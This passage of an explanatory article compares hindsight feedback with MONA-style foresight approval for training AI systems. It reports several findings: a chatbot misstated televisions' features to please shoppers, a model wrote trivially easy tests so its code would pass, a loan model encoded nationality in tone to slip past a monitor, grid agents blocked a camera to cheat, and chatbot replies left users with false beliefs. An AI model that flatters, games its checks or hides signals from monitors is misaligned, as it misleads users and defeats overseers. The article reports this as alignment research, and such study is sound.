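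As the chatbot was trained further on the immediate choices, shoppers' satisfaction rose but their actual results got worse. In one example, it told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

To measure results, the team gave a shopper 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8. These are the results for the 200 human shoppers:

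| Chatbot trained on | Average result | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate choices | −0.16 | 64% |
| Choices in hindsight | 0.43 | 23% |

People who used the first chatbot did worse on average than they would have by buying nothing. Their immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with their results, while ratings of the second chatbot did correlate with its users' results.

The benefit carried over to other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness, training with hindsight only on shopping tasks raised the average score for avoiding invented facts from 0.44 to 0.50. Training on immediate choices left it at 0.43.

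Shopping is an easy case for simulated hindsight. Each shopper had one clear requirement, a table recorded whether each product met it, and the consequences were known at once. Simulating what happens to the tenant who sends a letter to a landlord would require guesses about the landlord, the law and the tenant's next move. Errors in the simulation can teach the chatbot to give bad advice, even though, as Liang and colleagues rightly argue, they give it no incentive to deceive because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. If the simulator wrongly predicts that landlords always give in to threats, the chatbot will learn to recommend threats.

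### Ratings and regret in real conversations

Actual users provide some evidence of the same gap. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300.

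For ratings, they turned to more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment not their own | Lower |
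| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Lower |

Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". According to Anthropic, ratings were favourable in the moment but poor after people seemed to have acted on what Claude wrote.

The data are weaker than that summary suggests, because nobody rated the same conversation twice. The researchers often identified the last two groups by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Someone who regretted a message but never told Claude would not appear in those groups. The high ratings for risky conversations are more informative, but they may partly reflect who has them, since a person looking for reassurance might give any sympathetic reply a thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues have no data on how the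 same users would have rated a different reply. Anthropic also cautions that people who leave feedback may not be typical users.

The exception for false beliefs suggests that waiting for the consequences improves a judgment only if the person can recognise them. Most users who had acted on a false belief still held it, and they continued to rate the conversations favourably.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies, as users apparently did. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. Picking by its scores hardly changed the share of disempowering replies, so the model neither favoured them nor screened them out.

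### Approving steps without rewarding outcomes

Outcomes are a risky basis for reward when a model acts in several steps, because an early step can change how the later ones are scored. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose making the judgment earlier instead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer scores each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and training ignores whatever happens afterwards:

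ordinary training: reward for this step + rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of it

The approval is a forecast that the overseer makes before seeing the outcome. The model can still learn long plans, but only if their steps make sense to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then the program. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them but failed better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

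In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

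The last setting was a grid where an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the published neural-network runs. In those runs, agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of attempts, while those trained with MONA never cheated and did what the researchers intended 99.9% of the time.

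MONA cannot teach a good plan if the overseer fails to see its point. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder until it proved brilliant. An overseer scoring that move in advance would have rated it poorly. Partly because of this limitation, the team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

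MONA also depends on the overseer's foresight. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval scores in the grid task, the agent had to learn from rewards further ahead to do well, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. Even with large errors, they found a distance in between that worked. Heath replaced the perfect approval scores with ones learned from examples. The best version never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure could be due to too little training as much as to poor approval scores.

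The approval must not depend on outcomes either. In the loan task, when the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval score, the hidden signals of nationality returned. They cite this result as evidence against hindsight feedback such as Liang and colleagues', and recommend combining foresight with better ways of checking single steps.

However, the two methods guard against different failures. A chatbot can exaggerate a television's features in a single reply, and an overseer who believes the exaggeration will approve it. MONA does not prevent this, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Judging in hindsight would expose the exaggeration, but in the loan task it would reward the hidden signals because they led to decisions that counted as correct. An agent that shops for someone over several weeks could fail in both ways.
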